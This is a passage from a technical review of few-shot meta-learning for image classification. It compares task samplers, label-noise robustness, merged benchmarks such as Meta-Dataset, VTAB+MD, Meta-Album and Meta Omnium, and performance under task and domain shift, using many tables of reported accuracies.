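A model trained on only five classes lost between 11 and 18 points (second row), so some variety clearly matters. This limits Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that task diversity doesn't seem to help and that a handful of repeated tasks works about as well as random sampling.

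The "handful" is also more varied than it sounds. A batch contained 32 tasks of five classes each, and a random batch of that size covers about 59 of miniImageNet's 64 training classes. The model therefore saw nearly all the classes, but few of the millions of possible combinations. On tieredImageNet, a batch covers only about 129 of the 351 classes, yet MAML lost just 1.5 points and prototypical networks 1.1. The number of possible combinations seems to contribute little to accuracy.

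The claim of similar performance is also too strong by the paper's own significance tests. It rests on two samplers, the one that repeats a single batch and the one that repeats a new task within each batch. On Omniglot, miniImageNet and tieredImageNet, these did significantly worse than random sampling in 29 of 36 comparisons. The typical loss was small, with a median of 1.3 points, but a few were large. Matching networks fell from 94.7% to 76.1% on Omniglot when they trained on one repeated batch. (On Meta-Dataset the results were more mixed, but MAML scored barely above chance on several of its parts, which makes its comparisons there uninformative.)

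CNAPs lost more than most methods when trained on the single repeated batch, dropping 3.9 points on Omniglot, 3.6 on miniImageNet and 5.0 on tieredImageNet. Prototypical networks, whose body stays fixed during a task, lost just over a point on each benchmark. This suggests that a network may need varied tasks to learn how to adjust features, but it is only weak evidence because CNAPs differs from the other methods in many other ways.

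Two of the samplers draw a new task for every batch and differ only in whether they repeat it within the batch. Both score about zero on Kumar and colleagues' diversity measure, but MAML reached 48.2% with repetition and 41.8% without. The sampler without repetition gives the model far fewer images per update. Training longer with that sampler raised prototypical networks from 41.4% to 48.6%, the same as with random sampling, and MAML to 45.8%. Much of the gap therefore came from too little training.

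The last two samplers raise diversity above the usual level, but only within tasks. They choose five classes that look different from one another, which probably makes the tasks easier, because a model can tell a lion from a school bus without the finer distinctions it needs for two breeds of dog. The test tasks still contain random classes. On tieredImageNet these samplers mostly matched random sampling, and on miniImageNet they were usually slightly worse.

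The samplers varied how training tasks combine a benchmark's existing classes, whereas Miranda and colleagues' unions varied which kinds of image were available. So even if mixing miniImageNet's classes more thoroughly achieves little, adding drawings or satellite photographs could still help.

The regression results are harder to interpret. On sine waves with five examples, MAML had a lower error after training on one repeated task (0.79) than after training on random tasks (0.94). A model that had seen only one sine wave should not fit new ones that well, so the sampler may have worked differently in those experiments.

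### No sampler works best everywhere

Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning*, repeated these experiments with more samplers and methods, and found that the best sampler depended on the method and the dataset. On tieredImageNet, for example, using a pretrained network to choose dissimilar classes raised the accuracy of prototypical networks from 50.9% to 51.8% but lowered MAML's from 52.4% to 51.9%.

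Differences of this size don't seem stable. Repeating a single batch on miniImageNet raises the accuracy of prototypical networks by 0.6 points over random sampling in one of the paper's tables, but lowers it by 1.8 points in another. MAML's accuracy with random sampling is 49.3% in the first table and 48.5% in the second, and many of the gains and losses from changing the sampler are no bigger than this gap.

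Training on a single task throughout was again much worse, and MAML scored only 35.5%. Wang and colleagues also report that samplers with normal or high diversity usually did better than low-diversity ones when the test images came from a different dataset. Variety may therefore matter more when test tasks differ more from the training tasks.

Their own sampler uses a small network to give each training task a weight based on three scores: how varied its images are, how tightly each class clusters, and how much the gradients from the support and query sets disagree. The network learns these weights from the model's performance during training, rather than simply maximising variety. The sampler improved on random sampling by 0.1 to 3.5 points for every method on the four standard benchmarks. These gains suggest that the choice of tasks has some effect, but that diversity alone is a poor guide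 to which tasks are useful.

### Equal labelling costs and mislabelled images

*Is Meta-Learning Out?* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defends meta-learning on other grounds. It argues that the usual comparison is unfair because pretraining needs more information from labellers. Pretraining on miniImageNet requires them to place each image in one of 64 classes, while a 5-way task requires a choice among only five.

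They measure the cost of labelling as a reduction in entropy, H, and derive the expected number of correct labels for m images in C classes:

m′ = (m/C) · exp(H/m)

With no budget, the labels are random guesses and m/C of them are right, while a budget of m log C is enough to get them all right. By this formula, half the budget needed for perfect 64-way labelling would get only one in eight of the 64-way labels right, but it would be more than enough to label every image correctly within a 5-way task.

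This argument works best if each image appears in only one task. Ordinary meta-training reuses the same image in many tasks, alongside different images each time. To build those tasks, someone has to know the image's overall class or relabel it for each task, so the saving in labelling disappears. miniImageNet already has labels for its 64 training classes.

Guan and colleagues also prove that, for the same labelling budget and under certain stability assumptions, meta-learning has a tighter bound on its generalisation error when

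C₂² · k < C₁

where C₂ is the number of classes per task, k the number of images per class in a task, and C₁ the total number of classes. On Omniglot, with five classes per task and two images per class, the left side is 50 and the right side is over 1,600. miniImageNet has only 64 classes. The condition barely holds there with two images per class and fails with the usual 16 (one support image and 15 query images), which make the left side 400. Even where it holds, a tighter upper bound does not guarantee a lower error.

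Their experiments give a clearer result. They trained the same small network in three ways and gave some of the training images wrong labels. The table shows accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks.

| Dataset and method | No wrong labels | 15% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, pretraining | 94.5% | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Omniglot, ANIL | 94.4% | 91.7% | 80.6% |
| Omniglot, MAML | 94.5% | 91.6% | 80.7% |
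| miniImageNet, pretraining | 47.0% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| miniImageNet, ANIL | 46.8% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| miniImageNet, MAML | 46.8% | 41.6% | 37.5% |

With correct labels, the three methods performed equally well. With 30% of the labels wrong, meta-learning led by about 16 points on Omniglot and 8 on miniImageNet. These gaps are much larger than the average differences in the diversity studies. However, the pretraining baseline was again weak, scoring about 8 points below Tian and colleagues' four-layer version on clean miniImageNet.

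Feature adaptation can't explain the advantage, because ANIL keeps the body fixed during a task and was just as robust as MAML. Guan and colleagues suggest that the head absorbs most of the disturbance from wrong labels. They compared each layer's features from one training epoch to the next and found that noise made every layer of the pretrained network less stable, but mainly affected the head of the meta-learned ones. They therefore recommend meta-learning for unlabelled images, where the labels come from a clustering algorithm and many are wrong.

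The same paper also claims that more varied tasks improve meta-learning. In this experiment, the number of classes varied between tasks, from 5 to 10 on miniImageNet. Ordinary multi-task learning scored 35.9%, meta-learning with a standard head 41.6%, and meta-learning with a separate group of outputs for each number of classes 44.1%. But all three methods trained on the same mixture of tasks, so the scores only show which method handles that mixture best. Testing whether the mixture itself helps would also require training each method on tasks with a fixed number of classes.

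## What happened when benchmarks merged many datasets?

Merging datasets raised accuracy mainly on the kinds of images it added to the training data, such as handwritten characters and sketches. It helped little with most everyday photographs, and it didn't put meta-learning clearly ahead of pretraining. Pretrained networks had the highest average scores in most comparisons on Meta-Dataset and its extension, VTAB+MD. On two newer benchmarks, researchers trained small networks from scratch. Prototypical networks, which keep their features fixed during a task, usually scored highest on both.

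### Ten datasets in one benchmark

By 2019, most of the recent methods scored about as well as one another on Omniglot and miniImageNet. Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues argued in *Meta-Dataset* (2019) that the field needed a harder and more varied test. They combined ten existing datasets: ImageNet, Omniglot, Quick Draw (quick sketches of objects), aircraft, birds, textures, fungi, flowers, traffic signs and MSCOCO (everyday objects).

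Traffic signs and MSCOCO appear only in testing. In each of the other eight datasets, about 70% of the classes are for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. ImageNet's classes are split by meaning, with all carnivores in validation and all devices in testing, which leaves 712 classes for training.

The tasks also vary in size. A program picks a dataset at random and then usually between 5 and 50 of its classes. The support set can contain up to 500 images, and the number per class can range from 1 to 100 within the same task. For ImageNet, the program picks a branch of the class hierarchy, so the objects in a task can be closely related or very different. For Omniglot, all the characters in a task come from one alphabet.

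Each task takes all its classes from a single dataset, so merging datasets adds variety between tasks but not within them. For example, no task requires a model to distinguish a mushroom from a traffic sign.

### Training on ImageNet or on all eight datasets

Triantafillou and colleagues trained seven methods twice, once on ImageNet alone and once on all eight training datasets. One of the methods, Proto-MAML, was new. Ordinary MAML can't learn a starting point for the linear head because the number of classes changes from task to task, so it has to start the head at zero. Proto-MAML starts with the linear head that is equivalent to a prototypical network, then takes gradient steps on the whole network.

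The table compares Proto-MAML with a fine-tuning version of the pretraining baseline. Validation tasks determined whether this baseline fine-tuned the body as well as the head. The last column shows the average change across all seven methods when they were trained on all eight datasets.

| Test dataset | Baseline, ImageNet only | Baseline, all eight | Proto-MAML, ImageNet only | Proto-MAML, all eight | Average change in points |
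|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 60.9% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 82.7% | +26.0 |
| Aircraft | 68.7% | 72.0% | 56.0% | 75.2% | +18.3 |
| Quick Draw | 42.6% | 47.1% | 51.5% | 66.8% | +14.4 |
| Birds | 57.3% | 59.8% | 68.7% | 69.9% | +2.3 |
| Flowers | 85.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 88.7% | +1.5 |
| Fungi | 38.2% | 38.2% | 40.0% | 42.0% | +1.0 |
| Traffic signs (test only) | 66.8% | 66.7% | 48.8% | 52.4% | +0.3 |
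| Textures | 69.1% | 69.1% | 66.5% | 68.3% | −0.7 |
| MSCOCO (test only) | 34.9% | 35.2% | 43.7% | 41.7% | −2.5 |
| ImageNet | 45.8% | 43.1% | 49.5% | 46.5% | −4.9 |
| Average | 57.0% | 58.8% | 57.5% | 63.4% | +5.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from characters, sketches and aircraft. On the other seven datasets, the average change was a loss of about half a point. Triantafillou and colleagues attribute the gains to how much those images differ from ImageNet's. That explanation fits characters and sketches, but it fits aircraft less well because the aircraft images are ordinary photographs. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes but only a few kinds of aircraft, so the number of related training classes may matter as much as the style of the images.

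Traffic signs and MSCOCO, the two datasets used only for testing, are the most direct test of whether training on varied datasets prepares a model for new ones. Training on eight datasets instead of one hardly changed the average score on traffic signs and lowered it on MSCOCO.

The way training tasks were sampled may explain some of the losses. The program chose each dataset equally often, so ImageNet supplied only an eighth of the tasks in the merged training. A model trained less on photographs of common objects may well do worse on ImageNet and MSCOCO, even if mixing the datasets does no harm in itself.

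### How much did meta-training contribute?

Proto-MAML and the baseline were almost tied when trained on ImageNet alone, averaging 57.5% and 57.0%. When both were trained on all eight datasets, Proto-MAML led by 4.7 points. This looks like evidence that varied training favours meta-learning.

Proto-MAML's larger lead probably comes more from its test-time procedure than from meta-training on varied tasks. Proto-MAML differs from the baseline in both respects, so Triantafillou and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate them. They pretrained networks in the ordinary way and then tested them with the procedures of Proto-MAML, prototypical networks and matching networks. Meta-training usually gave a small benefit over this control when training used only ImageNet, but with all eight datasets the benefit often disappeared, and meta-training sometimes lowered accuracy.

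Starting meta-learners from a network pretrained on ImageNet often improved their results on photographs but worsened them on Omniglot and Quick Draw. MAML gained the most from pretraining.

The best method depended on the number of examples per class. Prototypical networks and Proto-MAML did best with very few, but the baseline, matching networks and MAML improved faster as the number grew.

### Fixed features trained on ImageNet alone

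A year later, Tian and colleagues tried their pretraining baseline on Meta-Dataset. With a frozen ResNet-18 trained on the 712 ImageNet classes, it averaged 68.0% over the ten datasets. They compared this with the best earlier ImageNet-trained result on each dataset, from any method, and those results averaged 60.9%. The baseline scored lower only on aircraft, with 63.1% against 68.7%. Self-distillation raised the baseline's average to 68.3%.

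Tian and colleagues compared their fixed-feature baseline only with other methods trained on ImageNet, but its average was also higher than the 63.4% that Proto-MAML reached when trained on all eight datasets. Proto-MAML with merged training was ahead only on the three datasets where merging had helped: Omniglot (82.7% to 64.9%), aircraft (75.2% to 63.1%) and Quick Draw (66.8% to 62.5%). The baseline was ahead on the other seven, and led by 25 points on traffic signs, which neither method had trained on.

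The quality of the baseline again made a big difference. Triantafillou and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline scored 11 points lower on average than Tian and colleagues' version, although both learned from the same ImageNet classes. That gap is larger than the gap between Proto-MAML and either baseline.

### VTAB+MD

Transfer learning researchers had their own benchmark, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). It has 19 tasks, each with 1,000 labelled training images. "Natural" tasks use ordinary photographs, "specialized" tasks use images such as medical scans, and "structured" tasks involve predicting properties such as an object's position or orientation. *A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches* (Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) combined VTAB with Meta-Dataset to form VTAB+MD.

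Merging Meta-Dataset and VTAB meant removing some overlaps. ImageNet was used only for training, because many pretrained networks had already seen all of its classes. The flowers and textures datasets were in both benchmarks, so each was kept in only one. That left eight test datasets from Meta-Dataset and 18 tasks from VTAB.

The leading method was Big Transfer (BiT), which has no meta-training. It pretrains a large network in the ordinary way and then fine-tunes it on each new task. BiT led every other method by the following margins:

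| Pretraining data for BiT | Lead on Meta-Dataset part | Lead on VTAB part |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.3 million images) | At least 3.5 points | At least 10.4 points |
| JFT (300 million images) | At least 7.8 points | At least 14.4 points |

These margins come from comparing networks of very different sizes. BiT used a widened 101-layer network, while the meta-learners used 18 or 34 layers and sometimes smaller images. Meta-learners are hard to scale up because training on a task means processing a support set of up to 500 images together. Dumoulin and colleagues also tested an 18-layer BiT on small images. It fell behind the two strongest specialised few-shot methods, SUR and CrossTransformers, on the Meta-Dataset part but still beat both on the VTAB part.

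Few-shot methods do poorly on VTAB partly because its tasks differ so much from those they were trained on, but the number of examples may also matter. With VTAB's 1,000 labelled images, a two-class task has about 500 per class, five times Meta-Dataset's maximum. Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning benefits from extra examples, so VTAB's larger training sets also favour it. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that Proto-MAML takes only a few gradient steps per task, which limits how much it can adapt.

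### Where the large network lost

BiT clearly failed on some datasets, which its average doesn't show. On Omniglot and Quick Draw, it trailed both SUR and CrossTransformers, even when pretrained on 300 million images. Larger networks did worse than smaller ones on Omniglot. On traffic signs, BiT did better when pretrained on ImageNet than on either of two much larger collections.

SUR suggests one reason. It trains seven feature extractors, one on each training dataset. For a new task, it joins their outputs and uses the support set to choose seven weights, one per extractor. A task with unfamiliar characters can rely mostly on the extractor trained on Omniglot. SUR does well on characters and sketches because it already has suitable features and only has to select them.

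CrossTransformers don't fit that explanation. Even when trained only on ImageNet, they beat the JFT-trained BiT on Omniglot, Quick Draw and traffic signs. They compare images part by part and align each class's examples with the query image, but their weights don't change during a task. So a model could beat BiT on the images least like photographs without merged training data or fine-tuning.

BiT's successes also depended on what was in its pretraining data. When Dumoulin and colleagues removed all classes related to aircraft, birds and fungi from JFT, about 3% of the images, accuracy on aircraft and birds fell sharply. Removing only the duplicates of test images made a negligible difference. Like a merged benchmark, a very large collection seems to help most with the kinds of thing it contains.

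### Can meta-learners catch up with better training?

*Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) addressed the memory problem with LITE, a method that passes every support image through the network but computes gradients for only a random subset, such as 40 images. It scales up the result to match the full gradient on average. This let meta-learners train on 224 by 224 pixel images with a single GPU.

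The best of these was Simple CNAPs. It keeps a pretrained body frozen, but a second network uses the support set to compute numbers that rescale and shift the body's features. The model learns this feature adaptation through meta-training. Simple CNAPs with LITE had the highest average on the Meta-Dataset part of the benchmark, though the comparison included only a small version of BiT. BiT still led on VTAB.

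The same paper tested prototypical networks with LITE, which allows a rough comparison between learned adaptation and fixed features.

| Part of the benchmark | Simple CNAPs | Prototypical networks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Dataset | 73.9% | 72.7% |
| VTAB, natural | 65.2% | 60.9% |
| VTAB, specialized | 71.9% | 64.2% |
| VTAB, structured | 30.8% | 25.9% |

Learned adaptation led by only 1.2 points on the merged datasets but by four to eight points on VTAB, which is further from the training tasks. This is consistent with the idea that merging many datasets creates little need for adaptation and changing the test tasks creates more. The evidence is weak, though, because the two methods also use different distance measures to classify images, and only prototypical networks retrain the body.

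### Meta-Album

Meta-Dataset takes up 210 gigabytes and reuses datasets that few-shot researchers know well. Ullah, Carrión-Ojeda and colleagues (2023) designed *Meta-Album* to be smaller, broader and less familiar. They collected 40 datasets in ten areas, including large animals, plant diseases, microscopy, vehicles, human actions and printed characters, and resized every image to 128 by 128 pixels. The standard version has 40 images per class and takes up 3.9 gigabytes. They released 30 datasets first and planned to add the rest after a series of competitions, but only those 30 were available by 2025, according to *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*.

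Ullah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch in two settings, one where the training and test classes came from the same dataset and one where they came from different datasets. Accuracy was lower with different datasets, but not dramatically. This may be because the datasets still overlap in subject. For example, a model might train on fungi and be tested on flowers.

Prototypical networks did best in both settings, except on 1-shot tasks from new datasets, where a pretrained network that refits only its last layer did slightly better. That baseline also beat MAML and matching networks. All the top methods therefore kept the network's body fixed during a task.

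The baseline may even have been at a disadvantage. It trained on 60,000 batches of 16 images, while the meta-learners trained on 60,000 tasks, each containing 105 images in the 5-way 5-shot setting.

An earlier competition used some of the same datasets and allowed outside pretraining. The winning entry combined pretrained networks and scored between 92% and 99% on the five final datasets. In each case, the training and test classes came from the same dataset. Ullah and colleagues took this as a sign that pretrained networks might make meta-learning "unnecessary for image classification problems". They recommend testing meta-learning without pretraining, to prepare for fields where no good pretrained network exists.

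### Meta Omnium

Every benchmark so far asks for one label per image. Bohdal, Tian and colleagues (2023) argue in *Meta Omnium* that such benchmarks may mostly reward good shared features, and that mixing different types of problem would be a better test of learning to learn. Recognising a cat requires features that stay the same when the picture rotates, while segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to the cat, requires features that rotate with it.

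Meta Omnium combines 21 datasets in a download of about 3 gigabytes. Models train on recognition, segmentation and keypoint detection (locating body parts such as joints). A fourth type of task, regression, appears only in testing and includes estimating an object's angle.

Bohdal and colleagues trained each method separately on recognition, segmentation and keypoint problems, and then on all three together. In the table, the first number in each cell is for separate training and the second is for mixed training. "New" means datasets absent from training. Recognition scores are accuracies, segmentation scores measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions, and keypoint scores are the percentage of keypoints located closely enough.

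| Method | Recognition | Recognition, new | Segmentation | Segmentation, new | Keypoints | Keypoints, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 70.4 → 65.9 | 59.4 → 58.8 | 75.8 → 63.3 | 57.2 → 49.7 | 27.8 → 20.1 | 33.3 → 33.0 |
| Proto-MAML | 50.5 → 58.5 | 49.7 → 63.7 | 46.4 → 53.0 | 44.1 → 43.2 | 23.6 → 21.6 | 22.5 → 33.3 |
| MAML | 58.7 → 59.1 | 61.6 → 58.5 | 54.7 → 43.3 | 42.1 → 37.4 | 25.4 → 24.3 | 33.0 → 23.9 |
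| Pretraining, new linear head | 48.6 → 46.0 | 53.4 → 50.9 | 34.0 → 41.5 | 22.7 → 32.6 | 22.1 → 19.9 | 26.9 → 23.5 |
| No training before the test task | 31.5 → 21.9 | 42.0 → 23.8 | 42.8 → 38.7 | 37.6 → 35.8 | 21.0 → 14.1 | 26.0 → 11.0 |

Prototypical networks had the best average rank after separate training and tied with Proto-MAML after mixed training. They were also the most robust on new datasets after separate training. Bohdal and colleagues found this surprising, because earlier work had suggested that unfamiliar data requires adaptation by gradient steps. If the benchmark needs different features for different types of problem, a method with a fixed body, such as prototypical networks, should struggle.

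A single model may handle both recognition and segmentation because the two tasks can use features from different parts of the same network. For recognition, the model averages the final features over the whole image, which discards information about where things are. For segmentation, it uses feature maps from several layers, taken before any averaging.

The best meta-learners clearly beat pretraining here, unlike on the other merged benchmarks. But the pretraining baseline started from a random head and took only 20 gradient steps. Goldblum and colleagues found that good features can look poor when the head is trained for only a few steps, so a properly fitted head might have closed much of the 22-point gap in recognition.

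Mixed training lowered the scores of methods that learn from training data in 33 of 48 comparisons. Bohdal and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of learning from such different problems outweighs the benefit of more data. The result in the last row of the table casts doubt on this. The method in that row trains from scratch on every test task, so the training mixture can't affect it, yet its recognition score on new datasets fell from 42.0 to 23.8. The likely cause is that the team chose settings such as learning rates separately for the two conditions, trying only 30 candidates each time. This may also explain some of the losses in the other rows, as well as Proto-MAML's gains.

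None of the methods gained a general ability to learn new types of problem. On the regression datasets, several results were no better than always predicting the average answer.

### Which methods lead now?

Recent work on Meta-Dataset mostly starts with a pretrained network and fine-tunes all or part of it on the support set. *FAD* (2025), a typical example, takes a ResNet-18 pretrained on the eight training datasets and, for each test task, updates only adapters, which are small modules added to the network. *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises* (2025) adds a way of handling bad support images to six existing methods, all of which fine-tune either the whole network or adapters.

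This kind of method seems to lead, but the methods are hard to rank strictly because they often start from different pretrained networks. The benchmark has also changed. *FAD* uses 13 datasets, five only for testing. *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (2025) uses 17 and leaves out ImageNet because it overlaps with the pretraining data.

Fine-tuning and adapters change the feature extractor for each task, so recent methods on Meta-Dataset rely on feature adaptation more than methods on the older benchmarks did. But they usually adapt by ordinary gradient descent, with a procedure that researchers design by hand. Their popularity suggests that changing the features helps on these tasks, especially when a class can have up to 100 examples. This is not evidence that a model has to learn how to change them from varied training tasks.

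### Does merging add the right kind of variety?

Benchmarks that merge many datasets have higher diversity coefficients, but a model can still solve their training tasks with one broad set of features. Researchers can combine all the training classes into a single classification problem, as they can with miniImageNet, and Triantafillou and colleagues trained their baselines on that problem.

Characters and flowers need different features, but a model can distinguish them from a single image. It can then use stroke detectors for characters and petal detectors for flowers without using the support set. Only a network too small to store all of these features would benefit from adapting.

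SUR comes closer to adaptation because it uses the support set to choose among several sets of features. But with only seven extractors, it is mostly recognising which training dataset a task resembles. Kirsch and colleagues' transformers went through a similar phase, in which examples helped only on tasks seen in training. SUR's results fit this pattern: it was strong on characters and sketches but weaker on VTAB than CrossTransformers, which had trained on a single dataset.

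Meta Omnium comes closest to requiring different features, but the model doesn't have to infer the type of problem from the examples, because the required output (a label or a map of pixels) already identifies it.

If the same image had different correct answers in different tasks, as when one task sorts fruit by type and another by colour, a model would need the support set to decide which features matter. VTAB has a few tasks like this. In one, the model predicts the position of a small white shape, and in another it predicts the same shape's orientation. But VTAB uses these tasks only for testing, so a model trained on Meta-Dataset doesn't learn from them.

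## What happens when test tasks come from a different distribution?

When the test images are very different from the training images, changing a network's features for each task usually helps. Ordinary fine-tuning of a pretrained network tends to work best. In the best-known comparison, every meta-learned network did worse than a pretrained network with fixed features. Meta-learning has done better mainly with small networks or little data.

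Researchers disagree about which benchmarks draw their test tasks from a different distribution. Setlur and colleagues argue that miniImageNet already tests models outside their training distribution, while Galan-Cuenca and colleagues, writing in September 2026, call it in-domain. These claims are compatible because the first is about tasks and the second is about images.

### New classes and new kinds of image

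Setlur and colleagues define a task by its classes, so training and test tasks come from the same distribution only if one random process could plausibly have produced both sets of class lists. miniImageNet has a task shift by this definition, because no test task contains any of the 64 training classes. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues judge instead by whether the images look alike. They find no domain shift in miniImageNet, because all its classes are colour photographs of animals, vehicles and other everyday things, and some are as closely related as meerkats and ferrets.

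| Training tasks | Test tasks | Task shift | Domain shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet's training classes | New photographs of the same classes | No | No |
| miniImageNet's training classes | miniImageNet's test classes | Yes | No |
| miniImageNet's training classes | Chest X-rays | Yes | Yes |

Chen and colleagues' test on bird species and Meta-Dataset's held-out traffic signs fall between the last two rows.

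Training and test tasks come from different distributions even when the classes are split at random. A random split of the images prevents such a shift in ordinary machine learning, but the unit here is the task. If tasks came from all 84 training and test classes together, only about a quarter of them would consist entirely of training classes. The chance of drawing ten such tasks in a row is less than one in a million, and meta-training uses thousands. If the tasks instead came from a far larger pool of classes, thousands of training tasks would have included thousands of classes, not 64.

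This argument shows that the two distributions differ, but not that they differ much. Since miniImageNet's classes were split at random, one could also describe the problem as overfitting to the 64 training classes, which training on more classes would reduce.

### When training and test tasks match

Setlur and colleagues used two other datasets to compare methods without a task shift. FEMNIST contains the handwriting of about 3,500 people. Each task is to recognise one person's characters, and the researchers split the writers at random between training and test tasks. Zappos contains photographs of shoes. Each task has a pair of attributes, chosen from 36, and the model must separate the shoes that have both from those that don't. Training and test pairs come from the same random draw.

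| Method | FEMNIST, 1-shot | Zappos, 5-shot, 1,000 training tasks | Zappos, 5-shot, 50 training tasks | miniImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 94.7% | 86.6% | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| MetaOptNet with ridge regression | 94.7% | 85.6% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| MetaOptNet with a support vector machine | 94.2% | 85.1% | 74.1% | 77.7% |
| First-order MAML | – | 80.1% | 69.9% | 76.0% |

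Prototypical networks came first or tied for first when training and test tasks came from the same distribution, but third on miniImageNet. Most of the gaps were small, though prototypical networks led by about three points on Zappos with only 50 training tasks.

The Zappos tasks are interesting for another reason. Unlike a miniImageNet photograph, the same shoe can be a positive example in one task and a negative one in another. If such tasks required feature adaptation, MAML should do well on them, but it came last, at least four points behind three methods with fixed bodies. A single body can probably encode 36 attributes well enough for a new head or a comparison with class averages to do the rest. (The full version of MAML might have done better.)

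Task shift can't fully explain the change in ranking. When Setlur and colleagues tested on shoe attributes absent from training, prototypical networks still led on 5-shot tasks, with 74.7% against 73.5% and 72.8% for the two versions of MetaOptNet. Shoes and handwriting differ from miniImageNet in many other ways.

A better comparison keeps the dataset the same. Setlur and colleagues found about 700 unused ImageNet photographs for each of miniImageNet's training classes and built test tasks from them. For tieredImageNet, CIFAR-FS and FC100, they held back a fifth of each training class's images for the same purpose. On new images of the training classes, the four methods ranked as they had on FEMNIST and Zappos. Two methods based on ordinary pretraining outperformed all four on new classes but did not beat the best meta-learners on the training classes.

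How far pretraining leads on these benchmarks depends on the task shift. Meta-learning seems to fit the training classes more closely and, as a result, do somewhat worse on new ones. The closer fit is not an advantage of feature adaptation, however, because prototypical networks, which don't adapt their features to each task, ranked first on the training classes, and MAML, which does, ranked last.

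Some training choices have the same trade-off. Training prototypical networks on tasks with more classes, as Snell and colleagues recommended, improved accuracy on new classes but reduced it on old ones. In a test on CIFAR-FS, using the same support images for a class in every training task had the same effect. Reusing support images makes training tasks less varied, so more variety does not always help under a task shift.

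### Too few validation and test classes

A task shift also makes it harder to choose a model. Researchers usually keep the version of a network that did best on validation tasks during training. Those tasks use different classes from the test tasks, so good validation accuracy doesn't guarantee good test accuracy.

Setlur and colleagues describe a prototypical network whose validation accuracy rose throughout training while its test accuracy began to fall after the 30th epoch. On FC100, the version of a model with the highest validation accuracy scored 0.7 to 1.2 points lower on the test than the best version, depending on the method. The best versions of different methods often differ by less than 1.5 points. Choosing versions by their accuracy on new images of the training classes worked well for prototypical networks on tieredImageNet but badly for MetaOptNet on CIFAR-FS.

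The small number of test classes is another source of error. Setlur and colleagues took two trained models whose accuracy differed by 0.5 points over 120 unused ImageNet classes, then compared them on 100 random sets of 20 classes. The worse model scored higher in 15% of the sets, and the better model led by more than one point in 25%.

Reversals are less common when the true difference is larger, but they still occur. With a larger pool of 552 classes, a one-point difference changed sign in 10% of the sets of 20 test classes. Using 160 test classes instead of 20 eliminated the reversals, even for a half-point difference. The usual margins of error don't reflect this problem because they measure only the variation from sampling tasks within a fixed set of classes. Drawing 10,000 tasks from miniImageNet's test set makes the margin very small, but all the tasks still use the same 20 classes.

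Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks with many training and test classes, such as tieredImageNet and Meta-Dataset. They also suggest that researchers interested in test tasks from the training distribution report accuracy on new images of the training classes, which takes little extra work.

### From everyday photographs to X-rays

In *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019) created the standard test of domain shift. They trained every model on miniImageNet and tested it on images of diseased crops, satellite pictures, skin lesions and chest X-rays, which they ordered from most to least similar to everyday photographs. Crop pictures are ordinary photographs of a specialised subject. Satellite pictures lack perspective, skin lesion pictures lack perspective and a natural scene, and X-rays lack both of these and colour.

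All the models used the same 10-layer network, a ResNet-10. The first four columns of scores are for 5-way 5-shot tasks. The last is the average over the four datasets with 5 and 20 examples per class. (Guo and colleagues also tested 50 examples, but MAML ran out of memory. Their published average of 38.75% for MAML counts the missing results as zeros.)

| Method | Crops | Satellite | Skin | X-rays | Average, 5 and 20 examples |
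|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, fitted head | 69.7% | 58.0% | 37.9% | 21.8% | 51.6% |
| Matching networks | 66.4% | 64.5% | 36.7% | 22.4% | 51.6% |
| Relation networks | 69.0% | 61.3% | 39.4% | 23.0% | 52.0% |
| MetaOptNet | 68.4% | 64.4% | 36.3% | 22.5% | 53.6% |
| Prototypical networks | 79.7% | 73.3% | 39.6% | 24.1% | 58.1% |
| MAML | 78.1% | 71.7% | 40.1% | 23.5% | 58.1% |
| Pretraining, fixed body | 87.5% | 75.7% | 43.6% | 25.4% | 61.8% |
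| Pretraining, last layer fine-tuned | 88.7% | 80.5% | 47.2% | 26.0% | 64.7% |
| Pretraining, all layers fine-tuned | 89.3% | 79.1% | 48.1% | 26.0% | 64.5% |

Fine-tuning all layers beat prototypical networks and MAML by 6.4 points. More than half of that lead came before any adaptation. The pretrained network with a fixed body was already 3.7 points ahead, and fine-tuning added the other 2.7. The type of head doesn't seem to explain much of the difference. In the fine-tuning experiments, replacing the linear head with a comparison to class averages, like the one prototypical networks use, lowered the average over all twelve tests only from about 67% to 66%.

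MAML can update its whole feature extractor for a new task, but it did no better than prototypical networks, which keep theirs fixed. The ability to adapt is therefore not enough under a domain shift, at least after training on miniImageNet. Fine-tuning made 100 passes over the support set, so it could change the networks more.

An untrained network with random weights beat some trained ones. On crop diseases, for example, it outperformed MetaOptNet by 1.3 points. A linear head can extract a good deal from random features when the classes differ in colour or texture. Matching networks fell below random weights in the overall average mainly because their accuracy on crops and satellite pictures dropped by about 20 points when the number of examples rose from 20 to 50. More examples shouldn't lower accuracy, so these results may reflect a problem with the implementation or settings.

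The benefit of fine-tuning varied by dataset. With 50 examples per class, it raised accuracy on skin lesions from 57.3% to 66.5%. On X-rays, the images least like the training data, it made no clear difference (36.0% without and 35.5% with fine-tuning). A larger domain shift therefore doesn't always make adaptation more useful. The support set also has to contain enough information to find better features.

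Guo and colleagues also measured how much each layer's weights changed during fine-tuning, relative to their original values. The first layer changed most, and they concluded that the lower layers need adjusting when the kind of image changes. But in their own tests, fine-tuning only the last layer was as accurate as fine-tuning all of them, so the large changes in the first layer were not needed.

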